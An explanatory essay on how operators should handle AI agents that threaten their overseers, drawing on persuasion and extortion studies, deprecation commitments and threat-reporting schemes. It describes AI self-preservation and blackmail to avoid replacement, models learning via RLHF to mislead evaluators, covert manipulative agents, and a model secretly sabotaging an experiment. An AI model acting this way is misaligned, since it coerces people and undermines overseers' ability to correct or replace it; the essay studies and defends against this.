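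A trial interview with Claude Sonnet 3.6 produced fairly neutral remarks about retirement, along with requests for a standard interview procedure and more support for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic developed the procedure and published a trial support page.

Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company kept the model available to paying users and, after the model asked for somewhere to share its reflections, gave it a newsletter for weekly essays. Staff review the essays before posting them but don't edit them. Anthropic acknowledges that a model's answers in these interviews may depend on the context and on whether the model trusts the company. It hasn't promised other models the same treatment.

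Anthropic gave several reasons for the commitments, including the interests of users and researchers and the possibility that models have experiences that matter morally. Another reason was safety, because some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. If retirement is less final, a model may have less reason to resist it.

In the threat game, such a promise reduces what a threatener can gain. In the earlier example, cutting the gain from 10 to 4 would raise the threshold from 25% to 50%. But the promise has to address what the system is trying to protect. The agent that blackmailed Kyle was trying to keep serving American interests, which a copy of its weights in storage couldn't do.

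### Prudence or concession?

A concession is something the operator grants because of a threat and wouldn't have granted otherwise. Anthropic made its commitments partly because models had made threats in tests, so a strict critic could say that the models gained something by threatening. A later model might read the announcement and draw the same conclusion.

Anthropic's commitments don't seem to have rewarded threats, mainly because no model got more by threatening than it would have by behaving well. The commitments cover models that never blackmailed anyone, and Anthropic trained its newer models not to do it. Claude Opus 3 got the most generous treatment, and the company chose it for its character and its popularity with users and researchers. A government that improves conditions in all its prisons after a riot in one has responded to the riot, but it has rewarded the rioters only if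 they get something that other prisoners don't.

Whether a promise is a concession also depends on when it is made. The insurance company could promise today, as a precaution, to keep an archived copy of every agent it retires. The same promise would be a concession if the company made it on Wednesday afternoon to the agent that had just threatened its manager, even if it had been considering the idea for months. It can still adopt the policy later, on its merits, provided that the agent gains nothing from the threat.

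### A combined rule for the email agent

These arguments suggest that the company should grant nothing in response to a threat but hear any complaint made without one. The agent's instructions would state both rules and name someone other than the manager to read complaints.

The rule is easy to apply in the original case. The company goes ahead with the replacement, and can do it earlier than planned if it wants to.

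Suppose instead that the agent tells the named person that Saturday's renewal notices will fail because the new system has no address list. This complaint contains no threat, and the company should check it. If the list is missing, the company may well postpone the replacement, and the agent will stay in service for a few more days because it was right about the list.

A message that contains both the complaint and the threat is harder to deal with. If the company ignores the missing list to avoid appearing weak, customers won't get their notices, but if it postpones the replacement, it seems to have given in. By definition, postponing isn't a concession if the company would have done it anyway, but in practice people are poor judges of what they would have done. The company could ask someone who hasn't seen the threat to decide how long the address list repair needs. Meanwhile, it can remove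 the agent's access to mail so that a delay gives the agent no extra power.

The same approach works when the agent threatens to tell investors about a misstated figure. Someone else checks the figure and corrects it if it is wrong. A company that left a false figure in its accounts to avoid appearing to yield would still be letting the threat control its decision.

Agents might also learn to phrase threats as complaints. Suppose an agent writes at length to the named person about how upset the manager would be if her letters came out. The message contains no explicit condition, but the agent has no reason to mention the letters except to apply pressure, so the company should treat it as a threat.

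A complaints procedure also won't help much if it never changes anything. In the scenario with Kyle, the model had reason to think an objection would be useless. The company doesn't have to grant complaints, but someone has to read them and be able to act on a good one. If nobody does, the instructions contain a false promise of the kind Redwood Research warns against, and agents will have another reason to disbelieve the next offer.

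## How easily can a model's output sway the people who judge it?

The insurance company's rule depends on reviewers to recognise threats and refuse them, and on whoever reads the agent's complaints to tell honest ones from manipulative ones. Experiments show that AI models can lead people to approve wrong answers and choose worse products, often without the people noticing that anything is wrong. There is much less evidence about threats, and no published experiment appears to have tested trained reviewers while an AI system threatened them. Operators therefore have to reason from studies of students and of crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online.

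### Training on human approval

A model can get better at winning approval without getting better at its task. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and further training pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings. If the raters tend to miss a certain kind of mistake, nothing in this process discourages the model from making it.

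Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared models before and after this kind of training. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers hired 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and gave them three minutes to decide which option was right. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to run a model's program if they wished and decide whether it was correct. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from a model before or after training, and they earned more for judging correctly.

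Training raised the evaluators' approval of the models' answers by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The evaluators also became worse at spotting mistakes. On the reading task, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% when the training used ratings collected for that task. On the programming task, that share rose by 18.3 percentage points.

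Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. The evaluators' comments suggest that the reading model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to keep a false argument consistent. In a pilot study for the programming task, people checking a program wrote only 2.4 simple tests on average, so the researchers imitated human approval by rewarding the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The model learned to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones, and its code became harder to read.

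The exact figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the models were small even for 2024 and the evaluators had only minutes to judge. The mechanism could still operate in larger models, since it requires only that raters predictably fail to check some things. A company that only rents a model still gets whatever behavior the developer's raters rewarded.

### Agents with a hidden aim

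Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave agents a hidden aim, unlike the models in the previous experiment, which had no instruction to change anyone's mind. They measured how far people followed the agents. The 233 participants discussed either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario came with one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful purchase might be a suspiciously cheap product with hardly any reviews, available only by pre-order. Participants rated the options, talked to an agent for at least ten turns and then rated the options again.

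All the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. A neutral agent tried to help the participant. A manipulative agent had instructions to steer the participant towards one harmful option. A second version of the manipulative agent had the same aim and a list of established psychological tactics.

For emotional problems, participants switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases after talking to the neutral agent, 42.3% after talking to the manipulative agent, and 41.5% after talking to the manipulative agent with the list. For purchases, the rate was about 60% for both manipulative agents. The paper reports the neutral agent's rate for purchases inconsistently, as 35.8% in the abstract and 28.3% in the results section, but both figures are well below 60%.

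The list of tactics therefore added almost nothing to the effect of the hidden aim, and it may have made the agent easier to detect. Among people choosing purchases, 28.9% of those who talked to the agent with the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% of those whose agent had no list. Large majorities of both groups still called their agent helpful.

These choices were hypothetical, and the products had no brand names, so participants had little to judge by except the descriptions and the agent's advice. A manager knows far more about her own department. But the researchers screened out people with physical or mental health conditions that might have made the experiment distressing, and some of those people might have been easier to manipulate.

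### Pressure that people can see

Hidden steering works partly because people don't notice it, but a threat has to be obvious to its target. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied a more visible kind of pressure, from apps that offer chatbots as friends or partners. Most of these apps have a financial reason to keep people talking. They sent 1,200 goodbyes to six popular apps. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies were manipulative, for example by making the user feel guilty or hinting at something the user would miss. The sixth, a mental wellness app, gave no manipulative replies.

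In a subsequent experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with a bot called Jessie and then sent it a goodbye. Jessie replied with either an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative messages modelled on the real apps. In the most coercive message, the bot wrote that it was grabbing the user by the arm and added, "No, you're not going." Participants could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

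| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Further messages (average) | Further seconds (average) | Pushback, among those who wrote back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 0.23 | 16 | not coded |
| Needy ("I exist solely for you") | 0.93 | 42 | 20.8% |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 6.4% |
| Demand for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 10.9% |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 32.6% |
| Hint of something more to say | 3.60 | 98 | 4.1% |

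The coercive reply drew about seven times as many messages as an ordinary farewell, but it also drew the most pushback. One participant asked, "Are you threatening me?" Writing back did not necessarily mean giving in. In the conversations that the researchers read and coded, 75.4% of the people who wrote back after a manipulative reply said again that they were leaving. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages but not why they stayed longer, which fits with people sending a short rebuke and then leaving.

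Hinting at more to say worked much better than pretending to use force. Still, 43.5% of the coded answers to the coercive reply were polite, and one person offered to come back that evening.

Jessie's reply was not quite a threat, because it named no harm that would follow. The user also lost nothing by leaving, whereas the manager who defies her email agent may lose her privacy. The experiment is more useful as evidence about manners than about threats, because many people stayed polite to software that was bullying them. A manager who does the same may find herself negotiating with the agent without having decided to.

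### Do manipulative messages work better?

If some pressure puts people off, the number of manipulative messages a model sends may be a poor measure of its influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured the frequency of such messages and their influence separately. The Google DeepMind team ran nine studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 crowd workers in Britain, the United States and India. They defined manipulation as influence that gets around a person's reasoning, as distinct from coercion.

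Participants gave their opinion on a topic before and after learning more about it. About a third of them read a set of cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of persuading them. In half of these conversations, the researchers instructed it to use manipulative cues such as false urgency and appeals to fear or guilt. In the other half, they didn't mention such cues and instructed it not to deceive anyone. They also tested whether participants would act on their opinions, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a small bonus.

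In the policy conversations, manipulative cues appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when it had instructions to use them and 8.8% when it did not. Both versions of the model influenced people more than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two. This suggests that the cues did not account for most of this influence, because people who met more than three times as many would then have changed their minds more often.

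Results in finance and health were more mixed. In finance, instructions to manipulate made the model better at strengthening people's existing opinions, but not at reversing opinions or getting people to invest their bonus. In health, the model reversed more opinions with those instructions. Without them, it was worse than the cards at strengthening existing opinions.

The type of cue also seemed to matter. In policy conversations, appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in what people believed and did, while disparaging other groups was associated with more change in belief. These correlations are exploratory, and the researchers did not adjust them for the number of comparisons they made. They also don't show that appealing to fear backfires. A model might do so only after people resist, and that resistance would then explain both the appeal and the smaller change.

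A count of threatening phrases in the log therefore shows an operator how the agent behaved, but not whether it influenced the reviewer. She may have ignored lurid threats, or been talked into a bad decision by calm messages. To check, the operator could compare her decision with that of a colleague who has seen the same facts but not the agent's messages.

### How persuasive current models are

A model may not need to manipulate anyone if it can argue better than people can. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated it again. Ordinary crowd workers moved ratings by 4.7 points relative to a chat about an unrelated topic.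 By the same measure, elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points, and AI models by about 13.

The debaters had chosen their topics, prepared for them and competed for cash prizes. In a second experiment, the researchers coached them using the AI that had beaten them, which narrowed the gap. The gap closed only when the AI was made to write at human length and speed. Before that, its replies had averaged 294 words and come almost instantly, while the debaters' replies had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds. Much of the AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much information it can supply. Limiting the length of an agent's messages to a reviewer might reduce its influence, though the restricted AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion.

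In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI systems with bad aims could also persuade the people who audit them, but the researchers did not test any auditors.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found no such effect on donations when the AI had no instructions to persuade. Some of the 572 participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Those who first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 chose to donate an average of £25.80, compared with £28.30 for those who discussed it with another participant and £30.40 for those who discussed it with nobody. These differences were not statistically significant.

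People nevertheless rated the AI's advice as much more convincing than human advice. One reason may be that the AI agreed with them more. It affirmed what they were doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. It also apparently adjusted its advice to each person. When asked directly how to split the prize, the same model gave all of it to charity in all 20 attempts, but in conversation the amounts it suggested averaged only £36.70.

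The canvassing and lottery experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of telling an AI to persuade, though that instruction is an obvious possible explanation for their different results. Operators also can't rely on reviewers to say whether an agent has influenced them. Participants in the lottery experiment praised advice that had no measurable effect on their donations, and many people who talked to the manipulative agents called them helpful and then made worse choices.

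### Games against an extortionate program

A person may comply with an AI's threat without being persuaded that the AI is right. Economists have studied something closer to this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing.

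Press and Dyson discovered strategies that let one player extort the other in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. One computer program that uses such a strategy cooperates only if its opponent cooperated in the previous round. Even then, it cooperates only 69% of the time if it also cooperated in that round and 54% if it defected. If a person always cooperates, the program cooperates in about 64% of rounds, and the person averages 1.9 points a round while the program averages 3.7. If the person always defects, both get 1 point a round. The person therefore gets 0.9 points a round more by giving in than by refusing, but the program takes three-quarters of their combined gain.

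In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 German students play 60 rounds of the game for money. Half faced extortionate programs, and half faced generous programs that weren't designed to earn more than the student. The students didn't know their opponent was a computer. They cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against the extortionate programs and 67.7% against the generous ones.

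The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played, but so many students resisted that these programs earned less than the generous programs. A student who cooperated 10% less often with the harshest program lost about 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortion refused to cooperate at all.

This suggests that people resent extortion enough to give up earnings to resist it. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) found an important exception. The study repeated the experiment with 256 students, told some of them that they were playing a computer, and extended some games to 500 rounds. Extortion earned more than generosity only when students knew about the computer and played the longer games. When they didn't know, generosity earned more,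 however long the game lasted. When they knew but played only 60 rounds, the two strategies earned about the same.

Students who knew they were playing a machine, and who played 500 rounds, gradually gave in to the extortionate program, cooperating 56% of the time in the first 100 rounds and 76% in the last 100. That program earned 2.94 points a round, compared with 2.26 for the generous program. Wang and colleagues suggest that people are less likely to demand fairness from a machine and that the students needed time to work out which choice earned them the most points.

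Reviewers are in a similar position, because they know they are dealing with software and may work with it for months. But the students had good reasons to give in that reviewers lack. Cooperating earned them extra money to keep and harmed no one else. They had no employer telling them to refuse, and refusing couldn't change the program's fixed strategy. Another difference is that the students had to infer the program's demand from the pattern of play, which is much less alarming than reading a message about clinic letters.

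Games between people suggest that power matters too. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, extortionate players in the stronger role earned 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 cents for others in that role, while their weaker partners earned 16.1 cents. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, partners resisted at their own expense but failed to make extortioners more cooperative. Extortion was profitable there only because of an extra €10 bonus. An operator normally has more power than its agent, though a manager with a secret may not feel that she does.

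### A robot that asks to stay on

The email agent tries to get the manager to cancel its replacement, so experiments in which people decide whether to switch a machine off are also relevant. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, invited 85 people, nearly all students, to spend about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. Each participant worked with it to plan a week and answered its questions about things like pizza and pasta. The experimenter then said over a loudspeaker from another room that the participant could switch the robot off if they liked.

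The robot begged about half of the participants not to switch it off and said it was scared. Of those 43 people, 13 left it on, compared with 1 of the 42 whose robot stayed silent. Among participants who tried to switch it off, those who heard the plea hesitated for an average of 10.0 seconds, and the others for 4.7 seconds.

The robot told jokes and talked about itself with some participants and kept to its tasks with others. This made no significant difference to whether people left it on. People hesitated longest, about 14 seconds on average, when a robot that had kept to its tasks suddenly objected to being switched off, perhaps because they didn't expect it. An office agent that has written only claims letters for months could surprise people in a similar way if it suddenly objected.

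The robot's objection was a plea, with no threat of harm, and participants didn't have to switch it off. Some who left it on said they felt sorry for it or didn't want to act against its will. Others said they had been free to choose, were curious about what it would do next, or were worried about doing something wrong. The result might have been different if participants had been told to switch the robot off. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an instructor told people to give a robot increasingly strong electric shocks. All of them went up to the maximum, although they showed compassion for the robot and felt uncomfortable.

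This is a reason to assign someone to shut the system down, because people seem less likely to yield to a machine's objection when they have been instructed to turn it off. The comparison is rough, since the experiments used different robots and tasks. A threat gives people a selfish reason to leave a system running, in addition to any pity they feel for it.

### What no experiment has tested

The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment come closest to real reviewers. They had relevant skills, practised on the task and earned more for good judgement, but no model threatened them. The people who received Jessie's coercive reply came closer to experiencing coercion, but they had no professional duty and could close the chat. No known experiment has had an AI threaten trained reviewers over a decision that was theirs to make.

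Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers can't ethically justify causing real harm to participants, so even large studies use small bonuses and invented products. These small stakes could make participants look either more or less resistant to persuasion than reviewers would be at work.

These experiments may exaggerate a model's influence, because participants have little to lose by leaving a robot on or choosing an imaginary fitness tracker, and so have little reason to check the model's output. A reviewer whose mistake could harm customers or get her fired would probably take more care, and she would have instructions and colleagues that a lone crowd worker lacks. Crowd workers may also follow an AI's advice because they assume the researchers want them to.

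But the small stakes may also make these studies a poor guide to how people would respond to a serious threat. The manager believes that a machine is about to expose a painful secret, which no participant did, and fear may affect her judgement. Participants could also assume that the researchers would protect them, whereas she may be too embarrassed to ask for help. Most of the conversations lasted minutes, which is too short to show whether repeated pressure would wear someone down.

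*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that threats swayed automated reviewers less than false claims did, and the same might be true of software in general.

Researchers could study people more directly without using anyone's real secrets. They could recruit experienced reviewers who consent to a stressful exercise and offer them a substantial bonus for accurate decisions. An agent would threaten to cut some reviewers' bonuses unless they approved a faulty piece of work, while other reviewers would see the same work without the threat. The researchers could then compare approval rates between the two groups and count how many of the threatened reviewers told anyone. Reporting matters because a reviewer who correctly rejects the work but hides the threat leaves her operator unaware that the agent is making threats.

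## Should reviewers ignore threats or report them?

Telling reviewers to ignore an AI agent's threats is ambiguous advice. A reviewer who "ignores" a threat may refuse the demand, stop reading the message, or tell nobody about it. Only the last of these keeps the operator from learning that its agent makes threats.

### Three meanings of "ignore"

If the manager at the insurance company refuses the demand, she goes ahead with Friday's replacement as though she had never received the message about her clinic letters. She can follow this no-concessions rule and still tell someone about the message.

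The reviewer might also stop reading. This can be sensible, because Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments suggest that AI models persuade people partly by giving them a lot of information, and a reviewer who reads only two lines of a long message has less to resist. But the unread part may contain a deadline or show that the agent has already copied the letters elsewhere. She can therefore stop safely only if she passes the message to someone who will read it, preferably a colleague with no secret at stake.

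If she deletes the message and tells nobody, she may have resisted the agent, but the company has learned nothing. A copy may remain in the log, but software that scans thousands of messages can miss a politely worded threat. A colleague who finds it there may not know whether the letters exist, but the manager does. The dispute is therefore about whether this kind of silence is ever good policy.

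### The case for telling nobody

One argument against reporting threats is that most reports will be false alarms, caused by fiction that a user requested or text that someone planted. If each one triggers an inquiry, investigators will waste time and may stop taking reports seriously.

Another argument for ignoring threats is that reporting them rewards a system that wants attention. *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations* (Fein and Vossekuil, 2000), a guide based on research for the US Secret Service, lists a demand for help or attention among the motives of people who threaten public figures. But an agent that starts each job with no memory of the last can't learn from the attention unless someone trains a model on the transcript. The manager can also report the message without answering it, so the agent gets no attention.

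The objection is harder to answer if the agent wants a rollback to an earlier version of the software. Suppose the company has just updated the email agent, and the new version writes that it will leak the letters unless the company restores the old one. Rolling back a faulty update is normal practice, so a report could lead directly to what the agent demanded. But the company can change its automatic response to a report so that it doesn't reward the threat. It could take the new version out of service and give the work to staff or to another company's model. If the manager said nothing, the version that threatened her would still have access to her mail.

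### What an operator can learn from one report

A report is a safety signal, an observation that should change the operator's estimate of how dangerous a model is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the change. The figures in this example are invented.

Suppose the company thinks there is a 5% chance that its model is disposed to coerce people. If it is, the chance that someone reports a threat in a given week is 40%. If it isn't, the chance is 2%, because reviewers sometimes report fiction or planted text. After one week with a report, the probability that the model is disposed to coerce is

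(0.40 × 0.05) / (0.40 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95) = 0.020 / 0.039, or about 51%.

Of 1,000 such models, 50 would be disposed to coerce, and 20 of those would produce a report that week. The other 950 would produce 19 reports. Nearly half of the 39 reports would be false alarms, yet each report should raise the company's estimate of the chance that the model is disposed to coerce from 5% to about 51%.

The objection about false alarms is stronger if dangerous models are rarer. If we start with a 0.1% probability that a model is dangerous, one report raises it only to about 2%, so 49 reports in 50 are false alarms. That would be a good reason to make the first check quick and simple, but not to stay silent, since a twentyfold increase in the estimate is still useful.

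Ignoring threats does harm because more weeks pass without a report. If reviewers report only one threat in ten, the company receives a report about a dangerous model in 4% of weeks instead of 40%, and waits an average of 25 weeks for the first one instead of two and a half. The table compares this with full reporting and with a third case, in which reviewers hide nine in ten threats made by dangerous models but report all the false alarms.

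| | Reviewers report everything | Reviewers report one in ten | Reviewers hide mainly real threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a report in a week, dangerous model | 40% | 4% | 4% |
| Chance of a report in a week, other models | 2% | 0.2% | 2% |
| Estimate after one week with a report | 51% | 51% | 10% |
| Estimate after ten weeks without one | 0.04% | 3.4% | 4.1% |

If reviewers report every threat, ten weeks without a report should almost convince the company that its model is safe. If they report only one threat in ten, the same ten weeks should barely change its estimate, and a company that doesn't know its staff are withholding reports will be far too confident. The third case, in which reviewers report harmless threats but hide embarrassing ones, is the worst because even a report is then weak evidence. It is also fairly plausible, since nobody minds reporting a harmless pirate story,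 but a manager may well hide a message about her own drinking.

Reports from different people are more informative when combined. Independent reports in two separate weeks raise the estimate to about 95%, but the reports may not be independent if, for example, the same doctored invoice reached two departments. Each manager may dismiss her own message as a glitch, and only someone who sees both messages can notice that they match.

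The same applies across companies that rent the same model. *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* describes a fatal plane crash into a mountain after the crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and barely missed the mountain. That airline quickly warned its own pilots, but nobody told the other airlines. During the investigation, the industry and the government agreed that the country needed a system for reporting near misses.

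### Do people who make threats carry them out?

The company will also want to know whether a threat predicts harm. The best evidence is about people, and some of it seems at first to support ignoring threats.

Fein and Vossekuil's guide draws on a study of all 83 people known to have attacked a prominent person in the United States, or approached one intending to attack, between 1949 and 1996. None of the 43 who attacked had sent the target a direct threat. Fewer than a tenth of the 83 had threatened the target or the police. But two-thirds had said or written something, for example to a relative or in a diary, that suggested they were considering an attack.

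Fein and Vossekuil still advise investigators to look into every threat. Their study began with attackers and looked back, so it measures how often attackers make threats, not how often people who make threats go on to attack. It therefore doesn't show that threats are unimportant. Fein and Vossekuil also suggest that the study may leave out some people who made threats because the police responded quickly and stopped them.

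The figures only partly apply to AI. An assassin has good reason not to warn a guarded target, but a blackmailer has to make the threat to get anything, so blackmail will usually come with a message. The study is more useful as a reminder that an agent that has never threatened anyone may still be dangerous, as Gemini 3.1 Pro was when it secretly sabotaged an experiment. An agent's written reasoning and its messages to other agents are the closest equivalent to the attackers' diaries, so reviewers should report alarming passages there too, even if nobody has received a threat.

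American schools have more experience sorting threats by seriousness. Many once relied on zero-tolerance rules, which led to cases such as the arrest of a ten-year-old over joking comments. Under the Virginia guidelines, which many schools now use, a team first decides whether a threat is transient, so that the team can resolve it quickly, or substantive, so that it needs a fuller evaluation and a plan to prevent harm. In an early field test by the psychologist Dewey Cornell, 70% of threats were transient, and no student carried out a threat.

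Later results are less reassuring. *BTAM* (Daviess, 2026), a review of what happens after schools assess a threat, describes two large studies in which about 10% of cases led to an attempted attack. Students attempted attacks in about 30% of the cases that teams rated very serious, 22% to 33% of those rated serious, and 7% to 8% of those rated transient. In one of these studies, which covered 166 schools, 7 of the 234 attempts caused serious injury. By contrast, the National Institute of Justice's *Student Threat Assessment* reports that about 97% of cases in Virginia ended without an attempt. The rates may differ partly because attempts were counted differently.

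The ratings seem to separate higher risks from lower ones. But the schools also intervened, so nobody knows how many students would have attacked if left alone. A transient rating doesn't mean there is no risk. In 2013 a Denver student killed a classmate and himself after a team had rated him a low-level risk. According to Daviess, the team overlooked available information and didn't follow up enough.

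Researchers have also tested the guidelines in a randomised trial. According to the University of Virginia's *VA Student Threat Assessment Guidelines Research*, students who made threats in the control schools were almost three times as likely to be suspended for more than ten days as those in schools that used the guidelines. Students in the schools using the guidelines were more likely to get counselling, and their parents were more likely to be called to a meeting. These results describe how schools treated students, so they aren't evidence that sorting prevents violence. But they suggest that an organisation can take every report seriously without responding harshly to all of them, which answers much of the worry about false alarms.

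An operator could sort reports in a similar way, but it should be slower to call a threat transient. An angry student may calm down by the afternoon, but a model has no comparable mood to get over. The same combination of emails could produce the same threat next month or in another department, so an apology from the agent is weak evidence that the danger has passed. More useful questions are whether the agent had the letters, whether it could have sent them, and what in its input might have prompted the message. The manager can answer some of these questions, but she is too involved to sort the reports.

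### Will employees report?

Nobody appears to have measured how often reviewers report threats from AI agents. The closest large studies are about phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to get passwords or install harmful software. Many employers send their staff simulated phishing emails and record who clicks and who reports them.

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, ran a 15-month phishing experiment with 14,773 employees of a large company, which had added a reporting button to its email program. They found that employees kept reporting at a steady rate, with no sign of fatigue. About 10% of the reports of simulated phishing emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30% to 40% within half an hour.

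On average, 68% of the reports were accurate, and nearly half of the 7,191 emails that staff reported outside the exercise were harmless. But software handled most of these, and the company's IT staff had to decide only 689 cases, or about one and a half a day, even though more than 21,000 people had access to the button. False alarms therefore don't have to overwhelm anyone if there is a good filter. A filter for threats would need to be more cautious, because wrongly discarding one report of blackmail could matter more than missing one scam.

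Other employers have had much lower reporting rates. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 192,840 simulated emails that an American university sent to 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020, in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*. Staff reported only 5.6% of them. People who had reported one email reported the next 43% of the time, compared with 4% for people who hadn't. Some of that gap probably reflects lasting differences between people, so getting someone to report once might not make them a regular reporter.

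Training seems to be a weak remedy. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, randomly assigned more than 19,500 employees of a Californian health system to different kinds of training or to a control group. Employees who clicked on a simulated phishing email saw a training page, or an error message if they were in the control group. The training reduced the average failure rate by only 2%, perhaps because more than half of the training sessions lasted under ten seconds. In Lain and colleagues' experiment, employees assigned to training clicked more often than those who weren't. Many who remembered the training page said it had made them feel safe, which suggests they trusted the company to protect them.

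Reporting may be easier to encourage than avoiding a trap, which is what those studies measured. Lain and colleagues found that employees reported more if they received a message confirming that they had caught a malicious email. The comparison wasn't fully random, because only people who had made a correct report got the message, and they may have been keener or more skilled to begin with. Still, a prompt reply takes little effort, and an employee who never hears back has little reason to report again.

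It is hard to say whether threats would get more reports than phishing does. Phishing emails succeed by looking ordinary, and many of the university's staff never opened theirs, whereas a message threatening to publish an employee's medical letters would be hard to overlook. But an employee risks almost nothing by reporting a scam, while reporting blackmail may expose the secret. Lain and colleagues found that among employees who had fallen for a simulated phishing email and hadn't seen a training page, only 6% reported it straight away. Most probably hadn't realised their mistake, but some may have been embarrassed.

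A larger difference is the number of people who see the message. Criminals often send the same phishing email to many employees, and the company needs only one of them to report it. If 100 people receive it and each has an 8% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is above 99.9%. The email agent's threat goes to one manager, and if she has the same 8% chance, she probably won't report it. Because an operator can't count on many people seeing a threat, it has to make reporting easy for the person who receives it and have someone else check the log in case that person stays silent.

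### When the reviewer has a secret

Governments have long had to deal with employees being blackmailed. In the United States, *Security Executive Agent Directive 3* (2017) requires people with access to classified information to report any attempt to get it from them by blackmail or coercion. Anyone who fails to report can lose their clearance, which for many means losing their job.

The report has to include the date, the people involved, how they made contact, what information they wanted and the background. It has no separate entry for the secret the blackmailer is using, although an honest account of the background may reveal it. This rule covers only attempts to obtain protected information, so it doesn't apply to a blackmailer who asks for money. A company that copied the rule for AI agents would need to broaden it, because an agent is more likely to demand that someone cancel its replacement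 or approve its work.

A companion directive, *SEAD 4* (2017), sets out how officials decide who may hold a clearance. It treats concealed conduct as a risk if disclosure could damage a person's standing, because someone could use it to pressure them. Steps to remove that vulnerability count in the person's favour, as does good progress in treatment for alcohol problems if the person hasn't relapsed after earlier treatment. The U.S. Army's *Adjudicative Guidelines* add that officials may consider whether someone reported voluntarily. A government employee in the manager's position would therefore have a reasonable case for keeping her clearance.

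She might still not want to risk coming forward. Sean Bigley, who spent a decade representing people in clearance cases, writes on the website ClearanceJobs that people who report blackmail can lose their clearance over the conduct they were hiding. He thinks giving in is worse, because blackmailers who succeed usually come back with larger demands. His firm saw a couple of such cases a year, and he complains that security briefings barely mention the danger. His clients are a small and unrepresentative group, but the dilemma he describes is real, because the people who most need to report a threat also have the most to lose by reporting it.

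Aviation offers a way to lessen that drawback. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates and can punish American pilots, invited them to report safety problems. After six months the FAA had received no reports, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The pilots' union argued that the regulator couldn't be the one to collect them, and the space agency NASA took over. The new system offered confidentiality and, as the FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* explains, limited immunity from the regulator's penalties. NASA has since collected more than 2 million reports, and its analysts remove identifying details before sharing them.

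The FAA changed several things at once, so it isn't clear how much of the increase came from immunity and how much from the neutral recipient. The idea has also worked on a smaller scale. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* describes schemes within single airlines, which are typically based on an agreement between the airline, the pilots' union and the FAA.

The insurance company could set up something similar. The manager would report to someone who has no say over her pay or promotion, through a channel the agent can't read, which rules out her own mailbox. She could report that the agent had threatened to reveal private letters, and leave out what was in them. Whoever investigates needs to know where the letters are and whether the agent can send them, but usually doesn't need to read them. The company would promise not to punish her for the private matter or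 for a false alarm.

The company should probably make the same promise to someone who gave in first and reported soon afterwards. A manager who cancels the replacement on Wednesday and then fears for her job has a strong reason to keep hiding it, and the agent would keep its hold over her. If she can admit it on Thursday, the company can put the replacement back on schedule, and the agent gains a day at most. That limits the harm to the no-concessions rule, even though people may give in more readily if they expect forgiveness. The promise shouldn't protect an employee who told the agent to make the threat.

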